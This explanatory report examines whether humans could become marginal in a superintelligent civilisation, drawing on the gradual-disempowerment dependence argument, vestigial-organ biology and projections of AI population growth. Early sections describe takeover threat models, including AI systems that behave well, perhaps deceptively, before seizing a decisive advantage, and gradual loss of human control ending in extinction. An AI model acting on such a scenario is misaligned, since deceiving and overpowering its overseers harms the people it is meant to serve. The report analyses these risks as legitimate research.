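# Could humans become a minor or vestigial part of a superintelligent civilisation?

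## The claim, its history and the terms it needs

Some writers on artificial intelligence think that humans could survive the arrival of superintelligence but matter very little afterwards, as a minor or vestigial part of a superintelligent civilisation. Superintelligence here means an AI system, or a collection of them, that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. A superintelligent civilisation is a society in which such systems do most of the thinking, producing and deciding. Biologists call an organ vestigial when it has lost most or all of the function for which it evolved. Applied to people, the word means still present but no longer needed.

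A resident of such a society might live in a warm flat, eat well, see good doctors and spend her afternoons with friends. She votes, but the politicians she elects sign laws that AI systems drafted and that neither they nor their staff could check. Most of the country's electricity powers computation whose purpose she could not understand even if someone explained it. If she and everyone she knows stopped working tomorrow, output would barely fall. Nobody has attacked her or means her any harm. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes an economy roughly like this, in which GDP grows and people may be no poorer than today, while almost all activity serves the operations of AI systems.

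### Small, unneeded, neglected

That picture contains three claims that people often conflate. The first is that humans account for a small share of the civilisation's population, output or influence. (Marginalisation, below, means a fall in that share, whether or not human lives get worse.) The second is that the civilisation would carry on much the same without humans. The third is that human interests count for little or nothing in decisions that affect humans. The usual word for this is neglect, which requires no hostility.

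Suppose only one worker in fifty in a rich country is a farmer, but everyone else would go hungry without them. If machines take over the fields, the country no longer needs its farmers, but it may keep paying them, mending their roads and consulting them on land law, out of affection or habit or because they vote. Neglect starts only when a later government lets the payments lapse and the roads crumble because nobody thinks about farmers when setting the budget. Each stage may make the next more likely. But an estimate of how many artificial minds could one day exist bears only on humans' share of the population, and a forecast of full automation does not establish how anyone will treat the people it displaces.

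Conversely, being needed has never guaranteed decent treatment, and history suggests that it gives people only limited protection. Plantation owners depended entirely on the people they enslaved. Kulveit and colleagues accept this, noting that states have seized property, revoked rights and driven people to genocide, all while relying on human participation. They claim only that this reliance left people some influence and meant that a system which failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed.

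### Disempowerment without a coup

Human marginalisation is distinct from extinction, which leaves no humans to be marginal. It could follow a sudden takeover, in which AI systems whose goals conflict with human ones behave well for a while, perhaps deceptively, and then seize a decisive advantage at an identifiable time. Kulveit and colleagues instead describe a gradual process with no such date. Firms, ministries and individuals each hand over work and decisions because doing so makes sense in their own situation, and no AI system needs to plan anything.

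But a sudden takeover might leave survivors, and a gradual loss of influence might end in extinction. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has compared the position of survivors after a takeover to that of animals in a zoo. Kulveit and colleagues think gradual extinction is plausible because keeping humans alive and well takes a large amount of land, energy and material, which people without influence may be unable to keep. They cite the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 put the chance that humanity gradually cedes control after the arrival of human-level AI, and dies out as a result, at 50 per cent. His estimate is a personal judgement without a model that others could check, but it does raise a real dispute about whether a minor place for humans could be stable or would only be a stage on the way to extinction.

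Two terms describe how far the process has gone. Under relative disempowerment, humans keep or raise their living standards but lose their share of influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some respects produce more art and reach more people than ever but remain marginal within the states around them. Under absolute disempowerment, humans lose the power to secure even their basic needs. They might go hungry if AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, or they might still be provided for. Kulveit and colleagues liken people in this condition to cattle on an industrial farm, which are fed and housed but have no way to make sure that the feeding continues.

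Kulveit and colleagues count a permanently marginal role for humans as an existential catastrophe even if people live comfortably. They use the term to cover the irreversible loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. Many readers will object to putting a prosperous life in the same category as extinction, but the explanation of how humans could become marginal does not depend on the label.

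### From Butler's letter to the 2025 paper

The idea is older than the computer. In 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the English writer Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, sent a letter titled "Darwin among the Machines" to a Christchurch newspaper. He wrote that machines were evolving far faster than animals, that some carried useless, rudimentary parts as animals do, and that machines would in time be to humans what humans are to horses and dogs. Butler thought people might live rather well this way, because the machines would still need humans to build and tend them and so would have reason to be kind. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, which suggests either that he took little comfort in this or that he was joking.

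The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, took away the reason for that comfort in 1965 by describing machines that, unlike Butler's, could design their own successors. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. People would never need to invent anything again, provided that the first machine was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, took the idea further in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, where he welcomed a future inherited by intelligent machines as humanity's offspring.

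None of the three said much about wages, taxes or elections. Kulveit and five co-authors tried to fill that gap in January 2025. Their paper cites as predecessors the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 imagined an economy that keeps growing after consciousness has vanished from it, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who in 2019 described a slow catastrophe in which machines get ever better at pursuing whatever people can measure. The 2025 paper added a single mechanism, which it applied in turn to the economy, culture and the state. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) then presented a shorter version, *Position*, at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main meetings.

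AI developers and economists also ask this question, because AI might do the new jobs as well as the old ones. In 2018 the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz contrasted AI with earlier machines, which took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic and left people to move into more complex work. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) compared what optimistic and pessimistic podcast guests had said about AI and jobs. It traced 23 of the disagreements to claims about cause and effect, and about 70 per cent of those were about whether history is a reliable guide to what AI will do.

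### The dependence argument

In their 2025 paper, Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people largely because they need people, and would drift away from serving them once that need ended. Their reasoning, called the dependence argument in this report, consists of six claims, which are restated below with a note on what kind of claim each one is.

1. Large social systems such as economies and governments give people, broadly, what they want, though nothing inherent in such systems guarantees it. This is empirical, and open to challenge from anyone who thinks that the systems do a poor job already.
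2. Two things keep the systems in line: deliberate human control, for instance through votes and purchases, and the systems' reliance on human labour and thought. This is empirical too, but awkward to test. The reliance has never been absent, as the paper concedes, so nobody has seen what happens without it.
3. If the systems come to rely less on human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want. This is conditional on AI that can replace people at nearly everything. Partial tests exist, such as states that live on oil revenue instead of taxes.
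4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. The bad rewards are a matter of record; the extra effectiveness is conditional on what AI can do.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can spread. Money buys policy, and policy makes more money. This is empirical, and the tobacco industry's long campaign to shape both law and opinion is the paper's example.
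6. If several systems drift at once, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the extreme unable to stay alive. This is conditional on everything above it.

The list omits a premise the argument needs, that AI will become the cheaper or better choice in almost all of these roles and that organisations will adopt it. Kulveit and colleagues defend this premise separately, mainly by arguing that a firm that keeps humans closely involved in every decision will lose business to one that does not. The process could start even without superintelligence, because AI that does nearly every job about as well as a person, at lower cost, would be enough. A superintelligent civilisation would therefore more than meet the condition.

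The argument depends on the second claim, and on the difference between its two halves. Someone who refuses to buy coffee from a company because she dislikes how it treats its growers exercises explicit control, because she intends to change what the company does. But she can also buy a cup at seven every morning near her office, and nobody arranged that for her benefit. She has money because an employer needs her work. The growers, shippers and baristas work because they want wages, and the café opens early because people like her will pay. Kulveit and colleagues call this implicit alignment, and they consider it more important than explicit control and easier to overlook.

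The distinction between explicit control and implicit influence is not always clear. The paper lists consumer choice as explicit control in its opening claims, but treats ordinary buying as an implicit influence when it discusses the economy. The inconsistency may be harmless, but control through buying depends on income, which most people get from being needed at work, so it would fade along with the need for labour. People who lose their jobs still have the same vote. Whether votes, laws and rights could hold by themselves once human participation is no longer needed is probably the central disagreement between those who accept the dependence argument and those who do not.

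AI researchers often use "alignment" to mean the match between one AI system's behaviour and its designers' intentions. Kulveit and colleagues use it more widely, to mean the degree to which any system satisfies what humans want, whether that system is a market, a parliament or a chatbot. They add that an institution aligned in this sense might still be unjust. The wider meaning allows their most distinctive conclusion, that a society could drift away from what its people want even if every AI system in it did exactly what its operator asked.

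### How people argue for obsolescence

Most people who predict human obsolescence reach it by a shorter path. For the 2025 version of their study, Truong and colleagues collected 463 transcripts of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews with scientists, technology executives and others, and had language models break the guests' opinions about AI into conclusions and supporting premises. The models also supplied premises that a speaker had left unstated but that the reasoning required. The 2026 revision groups the results into a catalogue of arguments. One of them, which six speakers made in seven separate chains of reasoning, has four steps:

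- AI systems reach or exceed human cognitive ability across broad domains.
- Humans no longer contribute a unique, necessary role, and become a biological bottleneck.
- AI systems copy themselves and operate independently, or simply count as the next stage of development.
- AI takes over the dominant role on Earth, and humans are left marginal or obsolete.

The second step needs an economic argument that the chain does not contain. Few workers today have a unique and necessary role, and employers hire them anyway, so "machines can do this" does not imply "nobody will want a human to do it". Four speakers make a parallel argument about jobs that supplies a little of what is missing. They say that once machines match people at programming, surgery or driving, demand for human work in those fields falls, and the remaining niches shrink as the machines improve.

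The four steps lead to a humanity that is small and unneeded, but they leave open how anyone would treat it. Three other speakers in the catalogue start from a similar idea, that advanced AI systems may lose interest in people, and conclude that people would be safe because such systems might simply leave them alone. The dependence argument is meant to supply the missing step from being unneeded to being neglected. It relies on institutions and involves no claim about what an AI system would feel.

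Truong and colleagues also looked for the earliest point at which optimists and pessimists disagree. In the revision, they compared 7,477 pairs of opposed conclusions about existential risk. The disagreement started with a forecast about 15 percentage points more often than forecasts' share of all premises would predict, and with a claim about cause and effect about 11 points more often. It started with a moral judgement less often than predicted. Taken at face value, this suggests that the two sides want much the same things but disagree about how the world works.

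That reading is doubtful for the subject of human obsolescence. In the 2025 version, speakers had left more than 90 per cent of the moral premises unstated, and the models filled them in. When Yampolskiy forecast that surviving humans might live powerless, like zoo animals, the models added the premise that such a life would be bad. He surely agrees, but Moravec might not have, and a method that fills in conventional value judgements will tend to miss people who hold unconventional ones. The high agreement reported among the three models is also weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement among three independent readings would be, because two models did the extraction and the third could read both their answers before settling the result. Finally, the guests of one podcast, about 88 per cent of them men, are a narrow sample of opinion.

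The 2025 version traced the whole disagreement between Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, to whether people can control AI. LeCun holds that engineers can control its behaviour by designing it well, while Yampolskiy holds that nobody can control a superintelligence. The dependence argument would hold even if LeCun were right, because firms and governments would be quickest to replace people with well-designed, obedient systems.

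## What makes an organ vestigial, and how far humans would resemble one

To call humans a vestigial part of a superintelligent civilisation is to apply biology's account of how organs lose their use and what happens to them afterwards. An organ stops being useful because the animal's surroundings change or something else takes over its job. Animals with a poor version of the organ then leave as many offspring as those with a good one, so natural selection stops removing the mutations that damage it. These mutations accumulate over many generations. Whether the organ then shrinks or lingers depends largely on how much of a burden it is to keep.

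Biologists have studied this most closely in the Mexican tetra, *Astyanax mexicanus*, a small freshwater fish. River tetras have eyes, but several populations whose ancestors entered caves are blind, though they can still breed with river tetras. A river tetra with a badly clouded lens probably dies before it can pass on the faulty gene. In a dark cave, the same fish may feed and breed as well as any other.

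Most mammals make their own vitamin C, but diet took over the job in the ancestors of monkeys, apes and humans. They probably got plenty from fruit and leaves, so a mutation that broke the gene for the last step in making it did them no harm. Every human still carries the broken gene. The loss left people dependent on food for vitamin C, which is why sailors who lived on biscuit and salt meat used to die of scurvy.

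### How long a useless gene lasts

Suppose that mutations disable an unneeded gene at a rate μ of one in a million per generation. A population of N animals, each with two copies of the gene, produces 2Nμ newly broken copies every generation. If a broken copy does no harm and no good, its chance of eventually replacing all the others by luck is 1/(2N), the same as any other copy's. Multiplying the two gives μ, and the size of the population cancels out. The probability that the population still has a working gene after t generations is therefore

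e^(−μt)

which falls to one half after ln 2/μ, or about 693,000 generations. That is roughly 17 million years for a species that breeds every 25 years, and 350,000 years for a fish with two generations a year. An organ goes faster than a single gene, because it usually needs many. If a fault in any one of twenty genes could blind a fish, the half-life of its sight would be about 35,000 generations. Some of the twenty probably do other work in the body too, though, and selection goes on maintaining those.

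Now suppose each broken copy of the gene raises an animal's number of offspring by a fraction s, because the animal no longer spends resources on something useless. Luck still decides the outcome when s is well below 1/(2N), where N is the effective population size. This is the size of an idealised population that would be equally subject to luck, and it is usually smaller than a head count. When s is well above 1/(2N), a broken copy's chance of taking over rises from 1/(2N) to about 2s, and the population loses the gene about 4Ns times faster.

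With an effective population of 10,000, the threshold is 0.00005. A saving of 1 per cent is 200 times larger, so the loss happens 400 times faster. The half-life falls from 693,000 generations to about 1,700, plus about 2,000 more for the broken copy to spread through the population. A saving of one part in a million would make almost no difference.

Useless traits seem to last longer when they burden the organism less. Even a useless gene that imposes little burden is decaying all the time, and it survives for a while only because the decay is slow.

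### What cavefish eyes cost

Eyes use a lot of energy, though Darwin thought useless eyes could do a cave animal little harm and put their loss down to disuse, as the commentary *Trade-offs in cavefish sensory capacity* recounts. In *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish*, Moran, Softley and Warrant (2015) calculated the energy used by the eyes and the optic tectum, the part of a fish's brain that handles vision. In a one-gram tetra, vision took 15 per cent of the energy the fish used at rest. In an 8.5-gram fish, whose eyes and brain are smaller relative to its body, it took 5 per cent.

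It is harder to say whether that cost blinded the cavefish. *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life* (Culver, Kowalko and Pipan, 2023) reviews the debate and discusses an earlier calculation of whether chance alone had enough time to do so in one Mexican cave, Pachón. The calculation used a small effective population, of around 200, and a mutation rate of one in 100,000, at which the formula reduces almost exactly to the one above. The review reports a 63 per cent probability that the population would have lost a working gene, assuming 50,000 years in the cave and five years per generation. But those assumptions give only 10,000 generations and a probability of about 9 per cent. Reaching 63 per cent takes 100,000 generations, or one every six months, which is close to the fish's generation time in the laboratory.

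A more recent estimate puts the split between cave and river fish at 161,000 to 191,000 generations ago, which raises the chance to between 80 and 85 per cent. But with a mutation rate of one in a million, the chance would be only about 15 to 17 per cent. So the case for luck depends heavily on a mutation rate that nobody knows precisely.

River fish also swim into the caves and bring working genes with them. *The importance of selection in the evolution of blindness in cavefish* (Cartwright, Schwartz and colleagues, 2017) models this immigration together with mutation and selection. Suppose one adult in a hundred comes from the river each generation, 1 per cent of the river population's gene copies are faulty, and mutation breaks one copy in a million. If blindness gives no advantage, the faulty version never gets much above 1 per cent in the cave. Cartwright and colleagues estimate that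 blindness in the Mexican cavefish must have carried a selective advantage of at least 0.005, and perhaps as much as 0.5, which they consider consistent with eyes using a lot of energy.

But the advantage may not have been saving energy. A gene called *sonic hedgehog* is active over a wider area in cavefish embryos than in river embryos, and altering its signalling affected the eyes, the jaws and the number of taste buds. Cavefish may therefore have become blind as a side effect of becoming better feeders. Many also swim towards vibrating objects, which helps them catch prey in the dark. The stretches of DNA associated with this habit overlap with those associated with small eyes, but Culver and colleagues caution that neighbouring genes with separate effects could produce the same overlap. They also note that cavefish embryos still start to build eyes, which then degenerate, so any energy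 saving probably comes from not running the eyes later.

Evidence from other fish is mixed. *Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* describes a blind cavefish that senses its surroundings with electric fields, which can take up to a quarter of a fish's energy. A fish that can sustain this is probably not short of food, and the paper concludes that it probably lost its eyes to neutral decay. By contrast, a study of a blind Chinese loach, *Brain Transcriptomics Reveals Molecular Mechanisms of Cave Adaptation in Triplophysa Loaches*, attributes the decline of its vision genes partly to neutral mutation and partly to a shift of energy towards smell and fat storage. The Mexican cavefish also saves energy in a way unrelated to its eyes. In *Eyeless Mexican Cavefish Save Energy by Eliminating the Circadian Rhythm in Metabolism* (2014), Moran, Softley and Warrant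 found that having no daily metabolic cycle saves it 27 per cent of its energy compared with river fish.

Culver and colleagues conclude that luck and selection most likely both contributed, and that most studies have tested for only one of them. This supports the lesson about the burden of keeping an organ, as long as that burden includes any benefit the organ prevents. If the *sonic hedgehog* explanation is right, the eyes could have disappeared even if they used no energy, because the fish gained something from the change that removed them.

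### The appendix and the whale's hips

Darwin listed the human appendix among useless remnants in *The Descent of Man* (1871), and noted that it sometimes causes death. In *Biofilms in the large bowel suggest an apparent function of the human vermiform appendix* (2007), Randal Bollinger, William Parker and colleagues proposed that it shelters useful gut bacteria, which can repopulate the bowel after diarrhoea. Comparisons across mammals give this some support, because the appendix seems to have evolved separately about thirty times and lineages have rarely lost it. Still, surgeons often remove the appendix, and most patients do fine without it.

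An inflamed appendix is dangerous, and about one person in thirteen gets appendicitis. If the organ were useless, we would expect selection to be eliminating it. In *Why We Get Sick* (1994), Randolph Nesse and George Williams suggested why it might persist anyway. A narrower appendix may block and become infected more easily, so selection could favour people with larger ones even if everyone would be better off with none. If so, a harmful and useless organ can persist because every small step towards losing it makes things worse.

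Whales descend from four-legged land mammals and still have small pelvic bones, which no longer connect to the spine or support legs. The muscles that control a male whale's penis attach to these bones, though many biologists long thought they were useless remnants. In *Sexual selection targets cetacean pelvic bones* (2014), James Dines, Matthew Dean and colleagues found that males have larger pelvic bones for their body size in species where females mate with more partners. The bones are vestigial in their original role as hips, although whales still use them in mating.

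People who were no longer needed as workers might likewise turn out to be useful in some way nobody has thought of. The appendix is a reason to be careful about calling anything useless, but relying on a use that no one can identify would be rash.

### Putting people in the organ's place

In the comparison, the civilisation is the animal and its human population is the organ. The organ's function is whatever the rest of the civilisation gets from people, such as work, ideas, taxes and soldiers. AI systems would take over that function, as fruit in the diet took over from the gene for making vitamin C.

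Institutions today suffer penalties for treating people badly, and these penalties protect people much as natural selection maintains a useful organ. A factory owner whose workers keep falling ill loses output. A government that lets its schools collapse collects less tax a generation later. According to the dependence argument, these penalties fade once factories and tax revenue no longer depend on people.

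Mutations correspond to ordinary changes in budgets, rules and habits that unintentionally make people's lives worse. A town closes a clinic to save on repairs, or a ministry moves its appeals process to a system that few citizens can follow. Today, somebody often notices the damage and reverses it. If nobody had a reason to, the same arithmetic would apply, but much faster. A legal protection that has a 1 per cent chance of lapsing each year, and that nobody would restore, has a half-life of 69 years. A cash allowance that nobody raises loses half its value in 35 years at 2 per cent inflation. These figures are only illustrations, but they show that people could end up badly off even if they cost little to support.

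People would burden the civilisation by using land, energy and materials, and by causing delay wherever a rule requires their consent. Competition would act as selection if firms, states or AI systems that devoted fewer resources to people grew faster than those that devoted more.

Even the 1/(2N) threshold has a rough counterpart. If supporting people took a tiny fraction of a very rich civilisation's budget, the saving from neglecting them might be too small to affect which firms or states came out ahead. The number of competitors would also matter, because selection is weak in small populations. A single dominant government or company would have no rival that could gain an advantage by spending less on people. How it treated people would then depend on what it wanted, which biology does not help us predict.

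Two complications in the cavefish story may also apply to humans. If some countries still needed their people, their laws and expectations might keep spreading to countries that no longer did, as working eye genes keep reaching the cavefish from the river. People could also lose out even if no one was trying to save money on them. For example, if a company builds a data centre on good farmland because the site suits it, the local food supply shrinks as a side effect.

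### Where the comparison breaks down

The most important difference between people and an eye is probably that people have interests and can act on them. They can own property, vote and prepare for a time when they are no longer needed, and they could pass laws to protect themselves while others still depended on them. But anyone who finds people expensive can plan ahead too, and could act much faster than evolution did in cavefish, because a government can cut a budget without waiting for the right mutation.

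Heredity also works differently in a civilisation. Almost every cell in a fish carries the same genes as its eggs or sperm, so a gene that shrinks the eye can spread by helping the fish to breed. A civilisation has no single genome and no offspring, and as far as anyone knows it does not belong to a population of rival civilisations. Firms and states do compete, but they copy one another's practices and seldom produce anything like a child, so selection among them is much looser.

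People also reproduce by themselves. A fish's eyes develop in each generation from inherited instructions, and if those instructions fail, later generations have no eyes. Human parents need no instructions from the civilisation around them, so a human population should be harder to lose than an organ. Reproduction could also bring people into conflict with that civilisation, since a growing population needs more land and food whether or not anyone has a use for it.

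Unlike cavefish, AI systems are designed, and engineers can try to build in a concern for people that does not depend on people being useful. Societies already keep expensive things with little practical use. Britain pays for a monarchy and for soldiers who guard its palaces on horseback, and we would not predict either from natural selection alone. But such things last because somebody who values them has the money and power to maintain them, and the companies that employ AI engineers face competition of their own.

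When a lineage of fish loses its eyes, nobody is harmed. Biologists who call those eyes useless mean useless to the fish. A person who is useless to a civilisation is still of use to herself, her children and her friends. The comparison can help explain how support for people might gradually decline, but it cannot show that this would be an improvement, even if it made the civilisation more efficient.

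### Butler's aphid

In his 1863 letter, Butler treated the useless parts of machines as signs of descent from older machines in which those parts had a use. He knew Darwin's theory. According to the notes in Butler's *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), Darwin, who had never heard of Butler, came across one of his earlier newspaper dialogues and sent it to an editor, praising its clear and accurate account of Darwin's views.

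Butler returned to the idea in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, which contains an imaginary treatise against machines. According to the treatise, one train's whistle warns another only because the second driver hears it, but a day may come when "those ears will be no longer needed" because machines can hear for themselves. This matches the first step in the biological account, with the human driver as the organ whose function passes to something else.

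A later passage of the treatise raises the possibility that man might become a kind of parasite on the machines, an "affectionate machine-tickling aphid". Aphids are small insects that suck sap from plants and excrete a sugary liquid called honeydew. Many ants drink it and protect the aphids that supply it. In nature the ants do the tickling, stroking an aphid with their antennae until a drop appears, so Butler reversed the roles, perhaps as a joke.

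In some respects an aphid is a better model for people than an organ is, because aphids feed and breed by themselves and depend on the ants only for safety. In return they supply the ants with honeydew, but ants that have more aphids than they need sometimes eat them. Butler's humans would likewise still be needed a little, and they would be secure only while the machines had a use for what they supplied.

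### A merged organism

The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg have proposed that people could stay necessary but lose their independence. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) starts from major evolutionary transitions, in which things that used to reproduce separately become parts of a larger individual. Single cells became animals in this way. Rainey and Hochberg rely most on the example of the complex cell, which began when two ancient microbes joined together. One of them became the mitochondria, which supply most of the cell's energy.

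Rainey and Hochberg suggest that humans and AI might merge in a similar way. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's press release about their article, describes a possible future in which humans supply reproduction and energy while AI serves as the centre of information. It cites as early signs the AI systems that already influence whom people meet and which jobs they get, and people's growing reliance on AI for memory and decisions. According to the Santa Fe Institute's summary, *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), humans could become subcomponents of something that AI coordinates, though nobody can easily predict whether the change would be beneficial.

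Rainey (2026) developed the idea alone in a second paper, *Autogenic transitions in individuality*. Humans make tools such as AI, so these tools do not start out as separate species that later join with humans. Rainey uses the term "autogenic transition" for a merger in which a lineage produces a new component that then becomes part of what parents pass on to their offspring. He sets demanding conditions. Combinations of humans and AI would have to vary, reproduce as combinations, and have offspring that resemble them. Only then could natural selection favour some combinations over others and adapt the whole.

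Most AI in use today does not meet these conditions. Rainey thinks current language models broadly resemble long-lasting infrastructure, which may affect which people do well but does not reproduce jointly with them. He considers a society to be a borderline case if its institutions ensured that people could have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system. AI systems could also meet the conditions if they began to copy themselves and evolve independently, and then formed a lasting partnership with people. Rainey expects such partners to have conflicting interests at times, so the partnership would need ways of policing them.

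Rainey considers inheritance the clearest route. In an earlier paper, *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), he argued that it would take little more than copying algorithms from the parents' devices to their child's. A family would then pass on its AI along with its genes. Any difference the AI made to how many children people had would also be passed on, and selection could act on the human and AI as a pair.

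This could happen, but the way people use AI now is far from it. Millions of people use the same few AI models, so human–AI pairs differ much less in the AI than in the human. People also switch assistants when a better one appears. A human generation lasts about 25 years, so selection on families is very slow compared with how quickly companies replace their models.

Rainey's business example avoids some of these difficulties. Companies compete and vary, but they do not usually reproduce. If a company stored its routines, training methods and ways of making decisions in an AI system, someone could copy that system to a new site, where it would recruit staff and run much as the original company did. Competition could then favour the combinations of AI and staff that reproduced most reliably. Rainey expects such companies to hire, train and keep people according to how well they followed the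 AI's routines.

He argues that if a merger did take place, having created AI would not protect people. The microbe that became the mitochondrion lost most of its genes and came under the control of the nucleus, and humans might likewise end up "essential but subordinate". Hochberg is more relaxed. In the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's release, he says that many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy yet produced more complex and stable forms of organisation. Neither man forecasts a merger. Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) says so explicitly of the second paper, and the earlier release says the outcome will depend less on the technology than on how societies and governments shape the relationship. Even a completed merger might not produce a single mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive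 integration*, asks what further organisation that would take.

The claim that people would remain necessary is the weakest part of this account. Power stations already supply AI with energy, and people consume energy that something else has to produce. Human reproduction is essential to a human–AI combination mainly because Rainey and Hochberg define the combination to include humans. Computer factories depend on human reproduction only while people still work in them.

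Even mitochondria can become dispensable. *Giardia*, a parasite that causes diarrhoea, has only tiny remnants of them, which produce no energy. In *A Eukaryote without a Mitochondrial Organelle* (2016), Anna Karnkowska, Vladimír Hampl and colleagues described a microbe from the gut of a chinchilla that has none at all. Its ancestors had mitochondria, but it gets its energy in other ways, and genes acquired from bacteria appear to have taken over the last essential job that mitochondria did.

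## How small the human share of minds and output could become

Humans can maintain their population without machines, but they reproduce slowly. Pregnancy takes nine months, and a child needs about twenty more years to become a worker. If a computer program ever had the skills of a trained adult, anyone with a spare computer could copy it in an afternoon.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) discuss digital minds, meaning software that can reason, make its own decisions and perhaps have experiences. They expect the number of such minds to grow exponentially, or faster, as long as the minds' output pays for more hardware. Changes that take a human population centuries would then happen within a fraction of one lifetime. Upkeep could also be cheaper, since a digital mind doesn't need food, housing or transport. In one of their illustrations, the energy that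 keeps one person alive for a month runs ten digital minds for a year, so each person uses as much energy as 120 digital minds.

Digital minds could also think faster than humans. Computer chips switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that humanlike software could run at least thousands of times faster than a person. But running a mind faster takes more hardware, at first roughly in proportion to the speed. Chips that can run a thousand minds at human speed might instead run one mind a thousand times faster, so the number of minds can change a thousandfold while the amount of thinking stays the same.

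The paper does not forecast numbers. It assumes that engineers can cheaply match the human mind in software. Whether such minds would be conscious affects what they could fairly claim from others, but not how fast they could multiply.

### Falling behind while getting richer

Suppose an economy has two parts, one run by AI and one by people. Let r be the ratio of AI output to human output at the start, and let the two parts grow at constant rates a and h, compounded continuously. After t years, the human share of output is

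1 / (1 + r·e^((a − h)t))

The human share of minds and output depends on the starting ratio of human to non-human and on the gap between their growth rates, so it can shrink even while the human part is doing well.

Suppose AI produces 1 per cent of output at the start and its output grows at 30 per cent a year, while human output grows at 3 per cent. Total output starts at 100 in the table.

| Year | Human output | AI output | Human share |
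|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 134 | 20 | 87% |
| 17 | 165 | 164 | 50% |
| 25 | 210 | 1,800 | 10% |
| 34 | 275 | 26,900 | 1% |

People would notice little for the first decade. The human share of output would then fall from 90 to 10 per cent in about 16 years. By the time it reached 1 per cent, human output would have risen about 2.8-fold, as would each person's output if the population had stayed the same. Living standards could therefore rise even as the human share collapsed.

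A shrinking human share is also compatible with falling human output. The example assumes that the human and AI parts of the economy grow independently, but AI firms might take over farmland or power supplies that people were using. If human output shrank by 1 per cent a year instead of growing by 3, the human share would reach 1 per cent after about 30 years, only four years sooner. It would be hard to tell from the share alone that people were by then producing a quarter less than at the start.

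### From a trillion emulations to 30,000 agents

Some of the largest numbers come from *The Age of Em*, a 2016 book by the economist Robin Hanson. An em is a brain emulation, made by scanning a human brain and running a model with the same connections on a fast computer. An employer could train one em for a job and copy it a million times. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of the book, reports that Hanson expects at most a thousand scanned people to found clans of perhaps billions or even trillions of copies. A thousand clans of a billion would make a trillion ems, more than a hundred for every person alive today.

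According to the review, Hanson's baseline is an economy that doubles at least monthly, compared with about every 15 years now. At that pace, the fall that takes 34 years in the table would take a little over 13 months. In an interview with MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, Hanson said all humans would have to retire but would collectively get richer fast. He thought the em era might last only a year or two before something else replaced it. All of this depends on emulating a human brain in working detail, which nobody has done. Today's AI developers are taking a different route.

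In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse extrapolate from current AI. They estimate that the computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and that the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold a year. They multiply the two to conclude that the "AI population" could grow 25-fold a year, compared with growth of about 4 per cent a year in the number of human researchers.

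One projection starts with a hypothetical 100,000 AI researchers as good as human experts. If their number grew 25-fold a year, they would outnumber the world's ten million or so human researchers within 18 months and its eight billion people in about three and a half years. In the projection's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows only fivefold a year once it has matched human effort. The human share of research would still fall from a half to 1 per cent in about three years.

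The 25-fold figure may be too high. It assumes that doubling the effective computing power used to train models halves the cost of running them, but in a footnote MacAskill and Moorhouse derive a weaker rule, that halving the cost takes four times as much effective computing power. Under that rule, the AI population would grow about eightfold a year. As evidence for the tenfold fall in costs, they also cite prices for models at least as good as GPT-3.5, which fell about 500-fold in under three years, but prices reflect competition and profit margins as well as efficiency. Even eightfold growth would leave human researchers far behind within a few years, provided that AI could do their work.

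*Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in January 2026 by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, put the world's cumulative stock of AI chips at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, the Nvidia chips that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) estimates that this stock tripled during 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the counts include delivered chips that nobody has installed yet and don't subtract retired ones, and most of the estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5.

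Converting a count of chips into a count of minds introduces much larger errors. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) attempted this for OpenAI, whose models were producing around 19 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so the models' output would equal 80 million digital workers. But the company's GPT-5 model typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a software task that took a person an hour, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million.

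Epoch AI combined the two methods to get a median estimate of 7 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by a common estimate of the brain's gives only about 100,000. These figures cover only the tasks that AI could already do, so they don't show that OpenAI could replace 7 million employees.

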